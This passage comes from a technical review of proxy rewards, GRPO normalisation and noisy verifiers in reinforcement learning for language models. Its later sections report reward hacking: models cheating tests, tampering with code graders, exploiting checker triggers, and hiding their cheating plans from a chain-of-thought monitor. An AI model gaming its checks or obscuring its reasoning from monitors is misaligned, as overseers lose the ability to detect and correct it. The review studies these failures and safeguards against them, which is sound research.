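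A second set, which they call dopamine neurons, predicts how much each paragraph changes the chance of success. The training labels come from continuations sampled before and after each paragraph, as in VinePPO. The probe was trained and tested only on changes larger than 0.3, so there is little evidence of how well it works on ordinary steps with small effects.

Xu and colleagues used this probe to choose among four possible next paragraphs at each point in a solution. Accuracy on MATH-500 averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be correct. The probe results use the best layer, which may make them slightly too high. The probe guided a search and was not used as a training reward, so it is unknown whether its scores would stay reliable once a model learned to maximize them.

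*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses such a signal in training, but as a baseline. Its method, POISE, trains a probe on the policy's hidden states and token entropy to predict the average checker reward for a prompt. The probe could replace PPO's separate value network with much less computation. It also makes the advantages in a tied group nonzero, but doesn't rank the answers. If the probe predicts 0.2 for a prompt and all eight answers are wrong, each answer gets the same advantage of −0.2.

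## How proxy rewards are over-optimised and what limits it

A proxy reward usually agrees fairly well with the real goal on the answers a model writes early in training. As training continues, the model writes more of whatever the proxy scores highly, including answers that score well only because of the proxy's mistakes. The proxy reward then keeps rising while the real outcome levels off or falls.

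Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern. Human judgments at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. Smaller proxy models learned from its labels, and the researchers then trained language models on the proxies while tracking both scores. They measured a model's distance from its starting point as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. Under reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed

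$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors eat into it. The gain peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the formula can then be rewritten as

$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)}=\frac{d}{d^*}\left(1-\log\frac{d}{d^*}\right).$$

A run that stops at half the best distance gets 85% of the maximum gain, and one that goes 50% past the best distance gets 89%. At about 2.7 times the best distance, the gain is zero. Larger proxy models and more preference data raised the maximum gain.

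A reward model can work on one set of problems and fail on another. When Tao and colleagues trained with only their reward model on problems that a rule could check easily, accuracy on MATH-500 rose to about 80% by step 120 and stayed there. With hard-to-check problems, accuracy fell almost to zero by step 150, the collapse described earlier. With a mixture of the two, it reached about 80% at step 100 but also fell almost to zero by step 150. The reward model had learned from solutions that were easy to check, so the hard-to-check problems were probably outside the range where its scores were reliable.

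### Tiny differences in a tied group

As a precaution, trainers often give the proxy a very small weight so that it can only break ties. This fails with GRPO because it divides by each group's standard deviation. Suppose a verifier's score and a lightly weighted proxy add up to the totals below. The verifier rejects all four answers in the tied group and accepts only the first in the mixed group.

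| | Total scores | GRPO advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied group | 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 | +0.01, 0, 0, −0.01 |
| Mixed group | 1, 0.02, 0.01, 0 | +1.73, −0.55, −0.58, −0.60 | +0.74, −0.24, −0.25, −0.26 |

In the mixed group, the verifier alone would give each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58, and adding the proxy changes no advantage by more than about 0.02. In the tied group, the same differences in proxy score produce advantages almost as large as the one for a correct answer. Cutting the proxy's weight by a factor of ten wouldn't change the tied group's advantages, because the differences and the standard deviation that divides them would both shrink by the same factor.

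Even with a small weight, the proxy can have a large effect on a batch, because GRPO's normalisation makes the squared advantages average 1 in any group whose rewards vary, whether the variation comes from the verifier or the proxy. If 80% of the groups in a batch are tied on the verifier's score, the proxy supplies 80% of the total squared advantage. Le and colleagues found that tied groups made up 30% to 99% of each batch, so the proxy could easily dominate, and it would do so on problems where the verifier's scores can't offset it.

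The tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator works when every answer in a group gets exactly the same reward, but it offers little protection when the rewards differ slightly. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) relies on it to stabilise a reward that is nearly the same for every answer in a group. A constant of $10^{-6}$ halves the advantages only when the standard deviation has fallen to $10^{-6}$, and the standard deviation in the tied group above is 0.007.

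HERO's band of ±0.05 for rejected answers doesn't remove this problem, because it limits the proxy's influence only if nothing rescales the group afterwards. As in the earlier example of four rejected answers, dividing by the standard deviation turns the small differences back into full-sized advantages, and HERO's weight for prompts with little disagreement can at most halve them. In the mixed group, HERO increases the proxy's influence, because it stretches the gap of 0.02 between the wrong answers to 0.1, and their advantages become −0.45, −0.58 and −0.70.

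RL-ZVP and CPO avoid the problem by setting the advantages in a tied group directly from scaled token scores. They do not divide by the group's spread, so a small coefficient keeps the update small.

### When several rewards share a group

Research on training with several rewards has found a related effect in ordinary groups. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that, for unrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between one reward and GRPO's advantage is

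$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is that reward's standard deviation and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the model learns almost entirely from the second. A tied group is the limiting case. The verifier's standard deviation is zero there, and the advantages follow the proxy perfectly.

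Ichihara and colleagues' method, MO-GRPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them. They tested it by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with the original model's.

| Method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against the original |
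|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability score varied more than the accuracy score, so GRPO raised readability while accuracy fell. In one example, the model replied in simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. The damage depended on the model. With two others, GRPO also lowered the accuracy score, but the judge still preferred the translations after training to the originals.

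Dr. GRPO drops the division by the standard deviation, but this didn't stop one reward from dominating the others. Dividing every advantage in a group by the same number doesn't change the relative influence of each reward within that group, so dropping the division changes only how much the group counts compared with other groups. That makes it the right fix for a tied group with tiny proxy differences.

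*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch. This is meant to keep information that GRPO discards. GRPO gives two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same pair of advantages as two answers with totals of 0 and 2. GDPO makes the advantages for totals of 0 and 2 twice as large when one answer satisfies two criteria and the other satisfies neither.

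They also claim that GDPO can separate some answers whose total scores are tied. Their example has three answers that score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1. But the two sets of normalised scores are opposites, so with equal weights they cancel to zero. GDPO would separate these answers only if the criteria had different weights.

Separate normalisation has a serious drawback when the proxy is weak. In the earlier example of a mixed group, the verifier scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the proxy scores are 0, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.

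| Answer | From the verifier | From the proxy | Total, equal weights | Total, proxy weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | −0.90 | +0.83 | +1.64 |
| Wrong, proxy 0.02 | −0.58 | +1.51 | +0.93 | −0.43 |
| Wrong, proxy 0.01 | −0.58 | +0.30 | −0.28 | −0.55 |
| Wrong, proxy 0 | −0.58 | −0.90 | −1.48 | −0.67 |

With equal weights, a wrong answer is reinforced more than the correct one because of a proxy difference of 0.02. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), on training agents for caregiving, similarly objects that an attempt that breaks a safety rule can still get a positive advantage under GDPO if its other scores are high enough.

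GDPO, in the last column, is more useful here because it applies the weights after normalising, so a proxy with a small weight has a small effect. In the earlier example of a tied group, a proxy with a weight of 0.1 contributes at most ±0.14, compared with ±1.41 under GRPO. The batch-wide rescaling raises this to about ±0.31 if 80% of the groups are tied, and to ±1.41 only if all of them are.

In experiments on tool use with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs and GRPO averaged 30.2%. GRPO without division by the standard deviation reached 29.3%, but none of its answers had the required format. The correctness reward could range from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, which may be why the model didn't learn the format. If so, small rewards have little effect on training without the division, which keeps a weak proxy harmless but also prevents the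 model from learning from a small but important reward.

Liu and colleagues also tested a way to prioritise one goal over another. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems correctly in under 4,000 tokens. Length was the easier goal, and halving its weight barely changed the model's behaviour. They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. Under GDPO, this change raised accuracy on the AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% (the model scored 55.4% before training), but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

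Under this condition, all-wrong groups still provide no training signal, because every wrong answer gets no reward and the group stays tied. Verma also adopted a correctness gate after a search agent learned to exploit a weighted sum of rewards. He lists GDPO among the ideas that failed in his own runs.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

The verifier is itself a proxy for correctness. Suppose it accepts a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\rho^-$ of right ones, with errors that depend on nothing else. The expected reward of a right answer then exceeds that of a wrong one by

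$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

A verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones has $J = 1 - 0.1 - 0.2 = 0.7$. The average signal is weaker than a perfect verifier's but still favours right answers. It vanishes at $J=0$ and favours wrong answers when $J$ is negative.

Several studies find that training tolerates a good deal of such noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on short programming problems and randomly reversed the test results for entire groups of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score late in training stayed within one point of the 89.0 reached with clean results. It was two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially from 40%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the results at 20% noise are consistent with a loss of almost three points.

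Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, instead reversed verdicts on individual answers. With an exact checker, training raised the GSM8K score of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts reversed, two runs achieved 91% and 106% of that gain. With 30% reversed, the figures were 61% and 83%, measured on a separate validation set.

GRPO's normalisation exactly cancels the average effect of the reversals, as Hou argues, but only for expected rewards. In practice, GRPO normalises the rewards it actually receives. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the verifier has a 10% error rate, there is a 57% chance that it accepts at least one, and a single accepted answer gets an advantage of +2.65. Verifier noise can therefore cause a large random update from a group that should produce none. These updates cancel on average because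 the errors don't depend on the answer's content, but they add noise to training.

Reversing an entire group doesn't create this noise, because tied answers stay tied. This may help explain why, at 10% noise, Plesner and colleagues got a higher final score when they reversed whole groups (88.3) than when they reversed single answers (86.3) or single tests (85.2). The score with clean results was 88.4. They did only two runs each for single answers and single tests.

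Other studies report much worse damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and attributes most of the disagreement to the type of error. Wrong reference answers taken from a model's own mistakes lowered scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data, and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it. These errors are consistent, so they don't average out. The damage also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B lost about four points on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

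A checker's worst errors are false acceptances that a model can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker that wrongly rewarded the keyword "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. In another study, a language model judge sometimes accepted empty answers, and five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into writing nothing.

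Training reinforces such an error most easily in a group where every answer is wrong, because no correct answer shares the positive advantage and the falsely accepted one gets all of it. This agrees with the survey's finding that models most readily exploit a checker they can modify when legitimate rewards are scarce.

Proxy rewards for tied groups do not always fail. In one study in the survey, a process reward model served as the main reward, and the policy exploited it, with accuracy on GSM8K falling from 71% to 31%. The researchers avoided this exploitation when they used the same kind of model only for groups in which every answer had failed. This may have worked because the verifier still corrected the policy on every other group. According to the survey, however, each defence of this kind has support from only one task or a few models.

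### Gains without any information

When training on a proxy improves accuracy, what the proxy measures may not be the reason. In the best-known example, reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

If rewards are random, an answer's advantage is unrelated to its text, so the average policy gradient for freshly sampled answers is zero. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why models can still improve. Clipping may favour whatever the model already tends to write, such as reasoning in the style of code. The model may also have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so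 for 3.8%.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither explanation is sufficient, because some of its models also improved on newly generated problems. It compares two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one saved at the end of general pretraining and one saved shortly afterwards, when training on more selected data had begun. Both were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each source of answers.

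| Who wrote the answers | Mean gain, earlier version | Mean gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | +0.6 | +4.5 |
| Later version | +2.9 | +13.7 |

The later version gained more in both cases, so the outcome depends on the model being trained as well as on the answers. One of its runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but picking the best run by its accuracy uses information about correctness that the rewards lacked, so the mean gains are the fairer measure.

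The prompt mattered too. Another version of the model, trained on questions made of random tokens, rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%.

A study of a proxy reward for groups with no reward variance can test whether gains come from the proxy's scores by shuffling those scores among the answers in each group. The advantages stay the same size but no longer depend on which answer earned them, so any remaining gain comes from something else. Hu and colleagues used the same logic when they tested DATC with shuffled token weights. This control is most important for Qwen models, and 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used them.

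### Grading thoughts and internal activity

Some proxies score a model's written reasoning. They are attractive for tied groups because a grader can score the reasoning even when every final answer is wrong. But the model controls the text that the grader reads, and it can change that text without changing what it does.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI demonstrated this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat the tests. It often stated its plan in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, so a second language model could monitor that reasoning and detect the cheating. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training helped, but with more, the model kept cheating and stopped stating its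 plan, so the monitor became much less useful. They recommend against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

Hiding the reasoning from graders removes the direct incentive to make it look good. Some indirect pressure remains because GRPO still applies the final answer's advantage to every reasoning token.

Process reward models have a milder form of the same weakness. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43% of the reward gained by training against such a model came from the wording of the answers and disappeared when the researchers rephrased them.

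Scores from internal activations are harder to influence through wording alone. In *Features as Rewards*, the probes read only a frozen copy of the model. In another experiment from the survey, Phi-4-mini had learned to tamper with the program that graded its code. The researchers found a direction in its activations that tracked this behaviour, and they reduced the advantage of answers that scored high on it. The share of answers that tampered fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. A model trained against a probe for long enough may still learn to satisfy the probe without changing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

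### Comparing the safeguards

Limiting the proxy reward by the verifier's verdict has the best support. HERO beat simple weighted averages of the same two scores by a wide margin on hard-to-check problems, and the length reward worked better when only correct answers could earn it. In a tied group, the limit has to apply to the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO cancels a limit on the rewards. This conclusion rests on arithmetic, and none of these experiments directly compares the two kinds of limit.

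The simplest way to keep small reward differences small is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. With a single reward, this doesn't seem to hurt performance. In Hou's experiments, Dr. GRPO did slightly better than the standard version in both runs, though by no more than the normal variation between runs. With several rewards, the evidence is less favourable, given the translation results and the complete failure to learn the format.

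A KL penalty limits how far the model can move from its starting point, and so how much it can over-optimise. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, and that its effect was similar to stopping training early. The penalty can also make noise more harmful, because a noisy verifier weakens the reward signal but not the penalty, so the model settles closer to its starting point. Gupta and Joshi give this as one reason why some studies found lasting losses from random errors.

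Ensembles, which combine several reward models or judges, help only if the members make different mistakes. By one estimate in the survey, nine leading language model judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. Combining judges in a way that accounts for their shared errors improved accuracy in one study but did little in another. Neither study used the combined score for reinforcement learning.

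Training runs provide stronger evidence for updating the scorer. The judge that accepted empty answers improved after its developers trained it on the inputs that fooled it. Over ten runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42, and the update prevented all eight collapses across two datasets. A new search still found inputs that fooled the updated judge 9% to 31% of the time, so one update isn't enough. PRIME also continually retrains its scorer, but it needs a reliable outcome check to supply the labels.

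Occasional use of a trusted checker has limited benefit. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every ten steps made an otherwise permanent plateau temporary. Preventing a collapse required a trusted check every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

Early stopping depends on held-out checks, which must use a different score from training. Hou's first validation runs reused the training reward by mistake, so a model rewarded only for format appeared to have almost perfect accuracy for all 80 steps, when its true accuracy was about 24%. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

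Early stopping can save the best version of a model but can't improve it. The exact stopping point shouldn't matter much if the decline is gradual, as it is near the peak of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve. But in Tao and colleagues' run on mixed problems, accuracy fell from its peak to almost zero in 50 steps. Testing every 100 steps would have shown a successful model at step 100 and a failed one at step 200.
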